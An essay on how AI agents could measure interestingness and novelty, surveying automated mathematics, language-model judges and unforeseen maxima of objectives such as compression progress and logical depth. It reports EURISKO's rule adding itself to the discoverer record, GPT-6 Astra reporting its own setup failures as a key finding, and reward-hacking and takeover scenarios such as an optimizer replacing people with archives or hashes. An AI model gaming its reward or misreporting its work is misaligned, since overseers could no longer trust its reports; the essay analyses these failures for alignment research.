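Mathematicians often learn from a new proof of something they already know. A recent example is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on November 20, 2026, which the company's AI model, Claude, had helped to find. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. A version with 76,000 lines followed on November 25. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Michael Rubinstein, 2026) reports that computer checks confirmed both versions.

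The theorem was already known when the shorter version appeared. Even the first version would have given a mathematician who was already 99% sure of the theorem only about 0.015 bits of information about its truth. But the first version also removed the condition from the many published results that had begun with "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and the shorter version could add nothing similar.

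However, it did make the proof more accessible. Someone reading one line every ten seconds for eight hours a day would need about 16 years to read 17 million lines, but less than a month to read 76,000. The mathematician William Thurston argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians want understanding. In his view, the dispute over the computer proof of the four-color theorem had less to do with doubts about its truth than with the wish for a proof that people could understand.

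Line counts don't measure how much understanding someone gained by shortening a proof. An author can shorten a file by noticing that a thousand passages use the same argument and stating it once as a lemma. An author can also shorten it by replacing written steps with a command that makes the computer search for them again, which may teach nobody anything. A program that tries all possible proofs in order is even shorter, but a reader would learn nothing about prime numbers from it.

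Uses outside the proof would be better evidence. One could remove a lemma from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and measure how much longer the other proofs become. Counting the proofs that cite a lemma would instead rank facts such as x + 0 = x near the top. Removing such a fact adds little length if every proof can replace it with one short step, but removing a deep lemma might add a thousand lines in each of several fields.

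Bengio and Malkin (2024) propose a more general version of this idea in *Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician*. They consider a body of theorems good if it is short to state and many other provable statements can be derived from it in a few steps. The weakness of this criterion is that it counts all provable statements equally. Most are uninteresting, such as the value of 845 × 109, so a library that brought as many as possible within reach might be mostly about arithmetic. To get results that mathematicians would care about, someone has to decide which statements count for more.

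### Interestingness in automated mathematics

Programs that search for new mathematics have had to tell deep results from trivial ones since the 1970s, because they generate true statements much faster than anyone can read them. Douglas Lenat's AM (1976) began with about a hundred concepts, mostly from set theory, and about 250 rules of thumb for creating new concepts and rating them. One rule was to look at the extreme cases of a function. Applying it to the function that counts a number's divisors led AM to the numbers with exactly two divisors, which are the primes. It also conjectured that every number has a unique factorization into primes.

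After that, AM's new concepts became less and less interesting. Lenat and Brown (1984), in *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work*, attribute some of AM's early success to the programming language Lisp. AM stored its concepts as short Lisp programs, and a small change to a program often produced another meaningful piece of mathematics. AM therefore had an unusually good set of candidates to rate.

Lenat's next program, EURISKO, could also invent and rate its own rules of thumb. In *EURISKO*, Lenat (1983) describes a new rule that quickly reached almost the highest possible rating. The researchers found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers after other rules made valuable discoveries. EURISKO measured a rule's depth by its recorded contributions, and this rule had changed the record.

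*On the notion of interestingness in automated mathematical discovery* (Colton, Bundy and Walsh, 2000) compares five discovery programs, which rated ideas by properties such as plausibility, novelty, surprisingness, complexity and applicability. In Colton's program HR, applicability meant the share of known objects that a concept applied to, which is different from Yudkowsky's criterion despite sounding similar. In number theory, "is a whole number" scores very high on this measure, although it doesn't solve any problems. Zero scores low because it is only one number, yet arithmetic would be very awkward without it.

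HR combined its ratings in a weighted sum, and the user chose the weights. Its best-known invention is the refactorable numbers, which are divisible by the number of their divisors. For example, 12 has six divisors and is divisible by six. The concept is simple and a little surprising, and HR had no record of it, though two mathematicians had defined it earlier. But few other results depend on it, so it isn't deep in Yudkowsky's sense.

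Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti, which proposes inequalities about graphs, kept a new conjecture only if it gave a sharper bound than all earlier ones for at least one graph in the program's collection. This rule removes repetition very effectively, but a conjecture can pass by improving the bound for a single unusual graph.

More recently, researchers have tried to learn the rating itself. In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025), Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues had a language model write and repeatedly improve small programs that score mathematical concepts. They tested each program by using it to guide a search and counting how many well-known concepts the search rediscovered. The resulting programs did better than hand-written ones in elementary number theory and the theory of finite fields. But the test counts only concepts that mathematicians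 already value, so it cannot show that a program would give a high score to an important concept nobody has thought of.

### Asking a model trained on human writing

If human preferences will decide the matter anyway, an agent could ask for them directly. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) took this approach in *OMNI*. They argue that people can recognize an interesting task but have never managed to define what makes it interesting, and that any formula will fail once a system optimizes for it. (This is Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.) They used a large language model as the judge because it was trained on an enormous amount of what people wrote about things that interested them.

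Their agent still used learning progress to find tasks it could improve at. The language model then received a list of tasks the agent already did well and picked the remaining tasks that would be interesting to learn next. The researchers tested this in several environments, including Crafter, a simple two-dimensional game similar to *Minecraft*. They had added many dull variations of the same tasks to Crafter, such as collecting more pieces of the same material. Learning progress gave the agent a reason to practice these variations, but the language model mostly rejected them. The agent learned substantially more with the language model's choices than with learning progress alone.

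The successor *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) removes the fixed list of tasks. One language model writes the code for a new environment, and a judge compares the task with the most similar ones in an archive and rejects it if it adds nothing interesting. This solves the sameness problem in practice, because researchers don't have to choose a distance measure or a level of description, but as a result nobody can say exactly what the judge is measuring.

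The judge's ratings depend on its training data. If people write more about new cars than about new ideas, as Hanson would probably expect, the judge may learn to rate new cars as interesting. It may also underrate lessons whose uses no one has described yet, just as a judge trained on ancient Greek writing would have underrated the ellipse's value for astronomy.

For *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 researchers rated AI-generated ideas based on their own recent papers. They favored ideas that resembled their own, and cared more about whether an idea was probably true than about whether it was new. Language models used as judges agreed only weakly with these ratings, while a smaller model trained on the ratings did up to 27% better than leading models. But a judge trained on such ratings has presumably also learned the preference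 for familiar ideas, which would make it less suitable for testing novelty.

### How good the judges are

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well language models can tell good proposals for AI safety research from weaker ones. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience rated proposals written by an AI model. Their ratings yielded 92 pairs in which one researcher was confident that one proposal was clearly better. The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researcher's choice in 60% of cases, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

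The 60% is weak evidence of any skill. If 19 models had consistent preferences that were unrelated to the experts' and to each other's, the best of them would typically reach about 60% on 92 pairs by luck. But Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer, and it reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. So it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question they had been shown, and removing the question raised accuracy on these 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. Some models also changed their estimates by up to 25 points when the two proposals swapped places.

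In November 2026, Sarah Wang repeated the test with three newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two scored close to chance, and the third, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. Baig and colleagues had already found that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. This kind of judgment therefore does not seem to come automatically with general ability.

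The human figure of 77% also needs caution. Agreement was only 53%, barely better than chance, before the researchers discussed their ratings and the benchmark's designers removed the less confident ones. The 77% therefore describes cases where experts could agree, and an agent cannot expect most of its choices to be so clear. A reader commenting on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that they or the models had enough time to form a considered opinion.

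Models do much better at designing experiments once someone else has chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models fixed problems in AI research and had a separate agent write the code. The best human expert needed 2.3 times as much experimental computing as the best model to get equally good results (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) similarly found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. The Riemann hypothesis fits this pattern, since people had recognized its importance long before an AI helped to prove it.

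Groups of agents don't obviously solve the problem. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which 936 AI agents wrote and reviewed studies on a shared server. Their checks of each other's work were reliable when they ran the code, but they produced few new ideas.

Models, too, have difficulty recognizing an important result after an experiment. The research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met Epoch AI's standard for its employees. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and struggled to pick out the key findings.

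Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra had to test other language models. GPT-6 Astra allowed the models too little text for their answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. An agent that judged its own discoveries this way could mistake a fault in its experimental setup for a deep lesson about the world.

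## What a strong optimizer would do with such a measure

An objective can give high scores to science and art but still give its highest score to something worthless. Schmidhuber faced this objection when he spoke about compression progress at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI.

The New Atlantis (2009), a journal on technology and society, covered the talk live. Schmidhuber described art and science as ways of finding shorter descriptions, and mentioned an artist who could draw President Obama's face in five lines. The reporter was unconvinced and asked where the compression was in a Jackson Pollock painting.

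Yudkowsky gave his own account of what happened next in a 2016 talk at Stanford, and MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, published the transcript as *AI Alignment*. He recalled that Schmidhuber had offered better compression of environmental data as the one objective an AI would need. In the question period, Yudkowsky had agreed that science improves compression, but had said that the way to get the most out of this objective was to build something that encrypts streams of 1s and 0s and then reveals the key.

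Yudkowsky told this story seven years later and with some sarcasm. The New Atlantis mentions neither the question nor any claim that compression is all an AI should want. However, *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) credits Steve Rayhawk with a version of the objection that uses a pseudorandom generator and reveals the seed.

Schmidhuber does not seem to have replied in print, although Looks thanks him for discussing the paper. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, an interview posted on LessWrong, he said that attempts to ensure all AIs are provably friendly "seem doomed". He expected people to give AIs many different goals, and the survivors to decide in hindsight which values were good. He was predicting which objectives will spread, which doesn't answer an objection to this particular objective. More recently, in *Position*, Schmidhuber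 and Herrmann defined interestingness as the compression progress an agent can expect from further engagement. By that definition, an encrypted stream is very interesting to anyone who expects to receive the key.

### A billion zeros

Suppose an agent builds a sealed device that picks a random 256-bit key, encrypts a billion zeros with it, and sends the agent the result. The output of a good cipher looks like coin flips to anyone with limited computing time and no key. The agent knows the message is all zeros, but it still can't predict the encrypted bits, so it needs a billion bits to store them.

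Then the device sends the key. The agent can now replace the billion bits with the note "a billion zeros, encrypted with this key". The key takes 256 bits, and the decryption program, which the agent stores only once, takes perhaps a few thousand more. This saves nearly a billion bits. The device then picks another key and starts again. At a billion bits per second, each round takes about a second.

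For comparison, if someone recorded the positions of five planets every night for 20 years, to the nearest sixtieth of a degree, the record would have 36,500 entries of about 25 bits each, or about 900,000 bits in total. Kepler's laws could save at most that many bits, even if they predicted every entry perfectly, while the device saves as many in a thousandth of a second.

A law that explains more data earns more, but no activity can do much better than the device. An agent can never expect to need more than one bit to encode a binary digit, so it can expect to save at most a billion bits on a billion digits. The device comes within about one part in four million of that limit.

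The example also shows an odd incentive in ordinary science. Once an agent knows a law, new observations that fit it take almost no extra space to record, so the agent gets credit only for compressing data it collected before finding the law. An agent that suspected a law might therefore do better to collect data first and look for the law afterwards. Encryption is a very efficient way to do this, because the cipher keeps the agent from finding the pattern too early.

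The agent does all this without tampering with the reward or its own memory. It couldn't predict the data, and it did find a shorter description. But it learned something new only in the first round, and every later round repeats that lesson.

### Why unlimited computing would help

Looks points out that the trick depends on the agent's limits. If only the length of a program counts, the agent doesn't need to receive the key. It can store the first few hundred bits of the message and a program that tries every possible key until one reproduces those bits. The program then uses that key to generate the rest. This description is about as short as the one that contains the key, so learning the key shortens the agent's description very little.

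Counting the logarithm of the running time, as one version of Schmidhuber's theory does, changes little. Trying 2^256 keys adds about 256 bits to the total, so knowing the key saves a few hundred bits at most. But no real agent could finish the search, so the trick works on agents with limited computing power, and Looks notes that those are the agents Schmidhuber meant his principle for.

### Unforeseen maxima

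Schmidhuber was right that science and art can bring compression progress. It is harder to tell whether anything else brings more, because people looking for good ways to meet a goal tend to think of things they would like to see happen. An unforeseen maximum is an option that the measure's designers missed and that scores higher than the ones they had in mind.

Yudkowsky's other example in the MIRI transcript is an AI that tries to produce smiles. While it is weak, the best it can do is make people happy. When it becomes more capable, its options include giving them heroin. After its programmers add a penalty for administering drugs, it looks for ways to make the brain produce its own opiates. When designers forbid the best option, the optimizer moves to the most similar one they did not forbid, which Yudkowsky calls the nearest unblocked strategy. Repairs to compression progress have the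 same weakness.

Looks suggests weighting data by importance. Compressing a pseudorandom sequence would be worth nothing, while compressing books or pictures of human faces would be worth something. He thinks people do this too, which would explain why they care so much about faces and relationships. But a program can generate pictures of imaginary faces from a pseudorandom sequence. If each picture takes 100,000 bits to store, 10,000 of them take a billion, and revealing the seed lets the agent discard nearly all of those bits. The designers could assign no value to imaginary faces, but then they would have to define those as well.

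Another repair is to ignore data that the agent arranged. This would exclude the device, but it would also exclude every experiment, since experimenters arrange data too. If the rule covered only devices the agent built itself, the agent could pay someone else to build one. If the rule covered everything the agent had influenced, it might leave nothing to study. Yudkowsky describes a similar problem with penalizing an AI for its effects on the world. Once the AI learns about gravity, it realizes that every particle it moves has some effect on every other particle within reach.

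Capping the reward at, say, a million bits a day removes the reason to run the device all day. It doesn't give the agent a reason to do anything else, because the device reaches the cap in a millisecond. The agent may also keep working after it reaches the cap. Yudkowsky imagines a robot that scores 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't. The robot keeps pouring, because more water always makes it slightly more certain that the cauldron is full. An agent with a capped reward could similarly build spare devices to be more certain that it has reached the cap. A separate cap for each kind of activity would bring back the problem of deciding when two activities are the same.

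Designers could also reward growth in the agent's model instead of the bits it saves, and require that anything it adds save more bits than it takes to store. A billion encrypted zeros would then earn only the 256 bits of the key. But the agent could switch to 300-bit messages, each with its own key, because a key meets the requirement whenever its message is longer than the key. A billion bits of such messages would need 3.3 million keys, which would add more than 850 million bits to the model.

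### What would maximize epiplexity

Epiplexity, the length of the best model that runs within a time limit, handles the keys better if they are treated as random. The best program for a message followed by its key assigns every key the same probability and checks that the key turns the message into zeros, so it doesn't have to contain any particular key. The next table gives approximate figures in bits.

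| Data | Compression progress | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One encrypted message | 0 | 1,000,000,000 | close to 0 |
| The message and its key | 1,000,000,000 | 256 | a few thousand |
| 1,000 messages and their keys | 1,000,000,000,000 | 256,000 | a few thousand |

The first row follows from the theorem on pseudorandom data. In the other rows, the structure is the decryption program, and repeating the trick adds no more structure. An optimizer that sought epiplexity would therefore gain little from Yudkowsky's trick.

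The optimizer could instead use keys that it never reveals, as in the proof by Finzi and colleagues that some data have high epiplexity. Suppose each 256-bit key scrambles four random strings of 256 bits, and the data contain each string followed by its scrambled version. Including the key adds 256 bits to a program but lets it predict the four scrambled strings, which removes 1,024 bits from the rest of the description. The best description has 256 bits of structure for every 1,024 bits of chance, so structure makes up 20% of it, compared with about 3% for a trillion tokens of text.

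By this standard, a warehouse of noise scrambled by a cipher contains more structure than a library of the same size. Nobody could learn that structure, because finding the keys would require breaking the cipher. The definition limits how long the program may take to run, but not how long anyone may take to find the program.

In practice, an agent would have to rely on an estimate, such as the one based on a network's training curve. That estimate gives no credit for secrets the network can't learn. But it rewards memorizing random telephone numbers, so an optimizer would look for arbitrary material that the network can keep learning slowly without ever finishing, perhaps a game with a billion arbitrary rules.

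### Depth relative to human history

Logical depth, the time a nearly shortest program needs to produce an object, seems harder to inflate, because a fast process is unlikely to produce a deep object. In 2014 a LessWrong user proposed an objective based on logical depth after attending a talk by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Use logical depth relative to human history as objective function for superintelligence* imagines a "supercontroller", a machine that is extremely good at optimizing whatever objective it has. The user wanted an objective that would keep human history going, even if the result wasn't a utopia.

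Let u be a description of the universe at some future time, and h a description of humanity when the machine starts, including its DNA, brains and culture. D(u) is the depth of u, and D(u/h) is the depth that remains for someone who already has h. The author first proposed maximizing

D(u/h) / D(u)

The numerator was supposed to reward computation that takes humanity as its input, and the denominator to penalize computation that ignores humanity. The author thought this ratio might even be too conservative and could make the machine needlessly hostile to extraterrestrial life.

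During the discussion, the author changed the formula to (D(h) + D(u/h)) / D(u), and then to

D(u) − D(u/h)

A second post, *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2*, defends this last version by comparing two futures of equal depth. In one, human life and thought continue for thousands of years. In the other, crystals that power self-replicating machines cover the Earth and nothing human remains. The first future scores higher because h helps greatly in computing it and doesn't help at all in computing the second.

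To illustrate how much the change matters with invented numbers, suppose D(h) is 4 and depths add up when one process follows another, which the author also assumed as a rough guide.

| Future | D(u) | D(u/h) | First formula | Second formula | Final formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human history continues | 10 | 6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 4 |
| Crystals replace everything | 10 | 10 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Crystals replace everything except an archive of h | 10 | 6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 4 |

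The first two formulas favor the crystals, because D(u/h) is largest when humanity contributed nothing. The author said the final formula was "like the opposite of what I originally proposed".

The last row is a problem for the final formula as well. Someone without h needs 4 units of time for the archive and 6 for the crystals, while someone with h needs only the 6 for the crystals. The archive therefore scores as well as a living civilization. If depths add up, no future can score above D(h), because one can always compute h first and continue from there. The universe already has that score on the day the machine starts, and a well-protected disk is enough to keep it.

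A commenter on the first post asked about a similar scenario in which robots scan everyone's brain, lock the data in a secure facility and wipe out the living. The author replied that starting again from nothing would waste what humanity had computed so far. The author thought that an archive would still count as preserving humanity if it helped humanity survive until a safer time, and compared this to freezing the sick until a cure exists. Under the second post, another commenter said that the argument depended almost entirely on h, and asked why one shouldn't simply tell the machine not to let h cease to exist. The author granted that the derivation might be unnecessary if this was possible, but doubted that anyone could specify what is essential about humanity.

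### Factories, pads and hashes

Another commenter objected that the machine could use the people it kept as parts of a computer, with each person following simple instructions while the whole solved hard logic puzzles. The author answered that the resulting depth would owe little to people being involved, unlike in a world where everyone made ever more elaborate art about the human condition, because that art would depend on human history. The commenter saw no reason to expect the two worlds to differ in depth at the level of physics, and the author wondered whether the formula captured the intended distinction.

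The same commenter raised a more technical problem using one-time pads. A one-time pad is a random string as long as the message, and combining the two bit by bit gives a result that looks like coin flips to anyone without the pad. Suppose the pad is part of h and the message is very deep. Without h, the encrypted message u is random and shallow, so D(u) is small. With h, the shortest description of u contains a program that computes the deep message, so D(u/h) is large. The value of the first formula can then rise without limit.

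The author replied that h is deep, unlike a random pad, but conceded that something was seriously wrong with the formulas. The reply is only partly convincing, because a description of humanity could be deep and still contain much random detail to use as a pad. But the final formula blocks this trick, since a small D(u) and a large D(u/h) give a negative score.

Another commenter worked out that an optimizer following the final formula might apply a hash function to h again and again, then fill the universe with the result. A hash function scrambles its input into a string that looks random, and password systems repeat it many times to slow down guessing. Computing the output requires h, so anyone who doesn't already have h must produce it first. As another reader put it, making the universe easier to compute from h doesn't mean that the computation uses any interesting features of h.

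The author objected that tiling the universe with one hash would give it only a finite depth, and asked for an argument. The commenter answered that the hashing would continue "all the way". If depths add up, the hashes can't score higher than a living civilization, but they can tie with it, provided they are long enough that the shortest way to describe them goes through h. The machine would then have no reason to choose the civilization over the hashes.

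### Depth as a value in itself

In *Universal Ethics*, the philosopher Vidal and the computer scientist Delahaye defend logical depth as a basis for ethics. They argue that people already value things that took a long time to develop and would be hard to rebuild, such as living beings, symphonies and scientific theories. This measure explains why losing the last copy of a book is worse than losing one of a hundred, and why the members of an endangered species deserve special care. It would also apply to machines and extraterrestrials, regardless of what made them happy.

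Vidal and Delahaye derive three duties: to preserve organized complexity, to increase it, and to support whatever does either. A composer increases it, a recording helps to preserve it, and a library that keeps the recording supports both. They suggest that utilitarians could maximize the growth of organized complexity instead of human happiness.

An optimizer would also need a rule for combining the depths of different things. Vidal and Delahaye list five quantities it could maximize, without choosing one: the depth of everything taken together, or the sum, product, minimum or maximum of the separate depths. Two identical books taken together are hardly deeper than one, but the sum of their separate depths is twice the depth of one, so a machine that maximized the sum could fill the universe with copies of its deepest book.

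Taking everything together prevents that, but their example of Bitcoin suggests another maximum. They credit the blockchain, Bitcoin's public record of transactions, with great logical depth. To add a block, computers try one candidate after another until a block's hash falls below a threshold. If one candidate in 2^70 passes, a program can save about 70 bits per block by searching for the blocks that pass instead of storing them, but the search takes an enormous amount of time. This makes the record deep even if it contains no transactions. An optimizer could keep extending an empty blockchain forever, and the chain's depth would keep growing.

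The slow growth law doesn't prevent this, because it only rules out fast ways of creating depth, and a machine that controls everything within reach has plenty of time. Vidal and Delahaye would presumably reply that replacing people with blockchains violates the duty to preserve. But they don't say how much old complexity may be given up to create new complexity, and they accept that one duty can outweigh another. When asked how to compare a dictatorship with a democracy of equal complexity, they say that totalitarian societies would be preferable if they proved better at preserving and creating complexity. They believe the evidence favors democracies, but an optimizer would choose a world without people if the evidence favored that instead.

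Vidal and Delahaye also suggest a weaker use for depth, which is to explain why people value what they do. The blockchain is less of a problem for that use, because a theory of human preferences only has to work for things people come across.

### Why tests on weaker agents don't settle it

In the MIRI transcript, Yudkowsky compares testing an AI to drawing balls from a barrel. Someone who draws enough balls can estimate the proportions of black and white very well, but the estimate gives no information about a second barrel, which may contain green ones. Similarly, an agent that becomes more capable has new options, and its past behavior is a poor guide to how it will use them.

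Lehman and Stanley's maze shows this on a small scale, because their reward for novelty mostly stopped working once the robots could leave the maze. Agents rewarded for learning progress have done well in Atari games, but they can't build an encryption device there.

Even a very accurate measure can fail in this way. Suppose compression progress ranked activities by insight correctly in all but one case in a trillion. A person who chose a few thousand activities at random would almost certainly not encounter the exception. An optimizer that searched all of them for the highest score would pick the exception whenever it scored highest. The example of the billion zeros shows that a worthless activity can score close to the maximum.

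The danger therefore depends on who draws up the list of activities. An agent that uses compression progress to choose among a university's courses can choose badly, but it can't choose the encryption device, because that isn't one of the courses. If the agent can also add courses, the measure has to be accurate for every course it might invent.

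## Whether an optimizer would seek novelty without being told to

Designers would not need a measure of novelty if every capable optimizer came to seek novelty on its own. Tim Tyler thought optimizers would do so. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay *In Praise of Boredom*, he called boredom a universal instrumental value, meaning that nearly any goal would give an agent a reason to get bored, just as it gives an agent a reason to acquire energy. He argued that an agent that has to do science and build spaceships will get nowhere by doing the same thing all the time, so it will learn to stop and try something else.

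Yudkowsky had tried to answer this argument in the essay itself. He agreed that every agent must divide its effort between looking for better methods and using the ones it has, but he expected an efficient agent to stop looking once the search was no longer worth the effort. People, by contrast, keep wanting new things for their own sake. Evolution may have given us boredom because it made our ancestors explore, but we now explore whether or not it helps us, just as people enjoy sex while using birth control. In 2011 Yudkowsky added that ideal agents converge on one solution to the problem of when to explore, and that this solution leads to a future people would find boring and worthless.

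Tyler and Yudkowsky were partly answering different questions. Tyler was mainly asking whether an optimizer would explore, while Yudkowsky was asking whether it would value exploring for itself, and therefore continue when exploring was no longer useful. Whether anybody else would be interested in what it explored is a separate question, since an optimizer could spend its whole existence researching only wire.

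### The life of a paperclip maximizer

Yudkowsky's example is the paperclip maximizer. At first, it puts a lot of effort into researching how to make paperclips and how to harvest matter and energy from stars. It may make no paperclips for a long time, because harvesting first lets it make more later. An observer might take this phase for a thriving scientific civilization.

For each job, the maximizer uses only the best method it knows until it finds a better one through research. As the improvements get smaller, it moves resources from research to production. Eventually, more research would add fewer paperclips than the same resources could make directly. From then on, it keeps making paperclips by the same method.

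Even the early phase may contain less variety than this suggests because, as Yudkowsky points out, an agent can find better methods by thinking abstractly instead of by trying things.

Tyler objected that the maximizer stops exploring only because it has run out of things to explore, which is true of this example but not of optimizers in general. He also doubted that it could finish exploring early, because nearly any ambitious agent will want to expand through the galaxy, and experiments on that scale take a very long time. This is a good argument that exploration would last long, but not that it would make up much of the agent's activity, since a fleet could spend 100,000 years crossing the galaxy and build the same factory at every star.

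One of Tyler's own examples seems to support Yudkowsky's position. Tyler wrote that a gold-mining agent won't get bored of digging holes but will get bored of unprofitable scientific research. Yudkowsky fears roughly this future, with paperclips instead of gold.

### Two slot machines

Statisticians study the tradeoff between exploration and exploitation with bandit problems, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". Suppose one machine pays out a coin with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.5. An agent that doesn't know these probabilities has to try both machines enough times to learn which is better. If the better machine paid nothing on the first several pulls and the agent abandoned it for good, the agent would earn a tenth of a coin less on average with every later pull.

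The agent therefore has to play the worse machine often enough to be confident that it really is worse. Suppose the machine has paid out on half of n pulls. The probability that a machine with a true rate of 0.6 would do this badly is roughly e^(−Dn), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two rates, measured with natural logarithms:

D = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.0204

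After about 680 pulls, this probability has fallen to one in a million. An agent with a million pulls to play gains little from more certainty, while one with a billion pulls has more to lose from a mistake and should check a little longer. In 1985 the statisticians Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved that no strategy can avoid this checking if it performs well whatever the two probabilities are. In T pulls, such a strategy must play the worse machine at least about (ln T)/D times on average. The bound is exact only in the limit of very long games, so the figures in the next table are approximate.

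| Total pulls | Necessary pulls of the worse machine | Share of all pulls | Expected loss in coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| One million | 680 | 0.07% | 68 |
| One billion | 1,000 | 0.0001% | 100 |
| One trillion | 1,350 | 0.0000001% | 135 |

The number of exploratory pulls never stops growing, which is a point in Tyler's favor. But the agent needs only about 340 of them between the millionth pull and the billionth, or about one pull in three million. If the agent knows when the game will end, it has no reason to explore near the end, because it won't have time to use what it learns.

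By the standard of complex novelty, the agent repeats itself almost as much when it explores as when it exploits. When it plays the worse machine for the 900th time, it does so to confirm that the machine is still worse.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use a larger version of the problem in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine a superintelligence that wants to eat tasty cheesecake and can't calculate in advance which kind is tastiest. It has a billion galaxies and uses up one of them on a million years of experiments, never trying the same cheesecake twice, until it expects almost no further improvement. Then it turns the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it has found and eats only that kind until the end of time, knowing that a human would be bored but not caring.

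This agent does not get stuck with poor technology either, because it can investigate every useful technology while it uses up the first galaxy.

### When exploration keeps paying

The calculation with two machines assumes that their probabilities never change. Suppose instead that, once in a million pulls on average, a new machine opens somewhere in town and pays 0.2 coins more per pull than the agent's current one. Touring the town to look for it costs 10 coins. If the agent makes a tour every m pulls, the tours cost 10/m coins per pull. A new machine goes unnoticed for m/2 pulls on average, which adds a cost of m/10,000,000 coins per pull. The total is lowest when m is 10,000. The agent should therefore tour the town every 10,000 pulls for as long as it plays, so the share of its effort it spends exploring never shrinks.

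An unlimited number of options has a weaker effect. Suppose an agent faces endlessly many machines, each of which pays a fixed amount between 0 and 1 coin, with all amounts equally likely. A single pull reveals how much a machine pays. With a million pulls to play, the agent should try new machines until it finds one that pays about 0.999 coins, which takes 1,000 machines on average. With a billion pulls, it should hold out for a higher payout and try about 32,000. It explores far more than an agent with two machines, but the share of pulls it spends exploring still falls, from 0.1% to 0.003%.

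The outcome is very different if improvements compound without limit. If each day of research raises all later output by 1%, an agent with 10,000 days should spend about the first 9,900 on research and the last 100 on production. Tyler would be right about such an agent for nearly all of that time.

Proving theorems might require new ideas indefinitely, but making paperclips would not, because every paperclip takes some metal and there is only so much matter within reach. An optimizer whose goal was to determine as many Busy Beaver values as possible would always need new methods, since no finite collection of them can determine whether every machine halts. But whoever gave it that goal would have chosen one that keeps requiring new ideas.

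Competition could also keep the world changing. One LessWrong commenter argued that as long as intelligent agents compete, each has to keep adapting to what the others invent, so only agents that keep learning can stay powerful. The commenter compared animals that get bored, such as parrots, dogs and humans, with animals that apparently don't, such as spiders and sea urchins. Those that get bored tend to have larger brains, longer lives and fewer young, and have to cope with more varied surroundings.

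The comparison is rough, since the commenter judged which animals don't mind boredom partly by how little they move. But the argument shows that Yudkowsky assumes a single optimizer with no rivals left. If there are several, an arms race could keep them inventing for a very long time. They would still be inventing to beat each other, though, and the survivor could stop once its rivals were gone.

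### Boredom as an alarm

Tyler's claim is more plausible if boredom means any signal to stop the current activity. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay described boredom as a chorus of agents in the brain, each complaining that the current activity has not recently helped it achieve its goals. On this view, boredom makes people rotate among their goals, and it fades as they age because they have fewer goals left to serve.

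Yudkowsky had asked whether older people instead tolerate repetition better because they have less time left to use any discovery. Both explanations predict that boredom declines with age. But a commenter in his sixties said he tolerated boredom far less than he used to, though he had to work much harder to find anything new. He admitted that this was a sample of one.

Psychologists also describe boredom as a signal, though not exactly the same one. Danckert and Elpidorou (2023), in *In search of boredom*, propose that it signals that people have left a "Goldilocks" zone where a task engages their minds to the right degree. Trudel, Risko and colleagues, in *Boredom signals deviation from a cognitive homeostatic set point*, compare it to the signals that keep the body in balance and count it as one of several signs that the mind is using its resources badly.

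An artificial agent could use such an alarm, but an alarm for unserved goals would never go off in a paperclip maximizer that was making paperclips as fast as possible, because it has only one goal and is serving it. An alarm for idle mental resources wouldn't go off either if the maximizer had turned its spare computers into paperclips. Peer would not set off either alarm while a new vocation engrossed him. An agent can use these signals to detect that it is wasting its time by its own standards, but they don't give it a standard by which carving another table leg is a waste.

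One reader asked Tyler whether his argument was like saying that efficient optimizers experience hunger if they need to eat. Tyler replied that it didn't matter whether optimizers felt bored or only acted bored, since the dispute was about what kind of future they would create. He added that his own boredom was, to the best of his ability, purely instrumental. He is right that the feeling doesn't matter here, but someone who avoids repetition only when it interferes with a goal behaves differently in the long run from someone who dislikes repetition regardless.

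### Curiosity as a separate objective

Animals seem to have evolved curiosity rather than a way to calculate when exploring is worthwhile. Peterson and Verstynen (2022), in *Embracing curiosity eliminates the exploration-exploitation dilemma*, argue that this can be the better design. They note that the usual dilemma arises because exploration and exploitation share one objective. When a bee leaves a good flower to look for a better one, it risks losing pollen in order to find more. They propose giving the bee two objectives, pollen and learning, and letting it pursue whichever it expects to be worth more at the moment.

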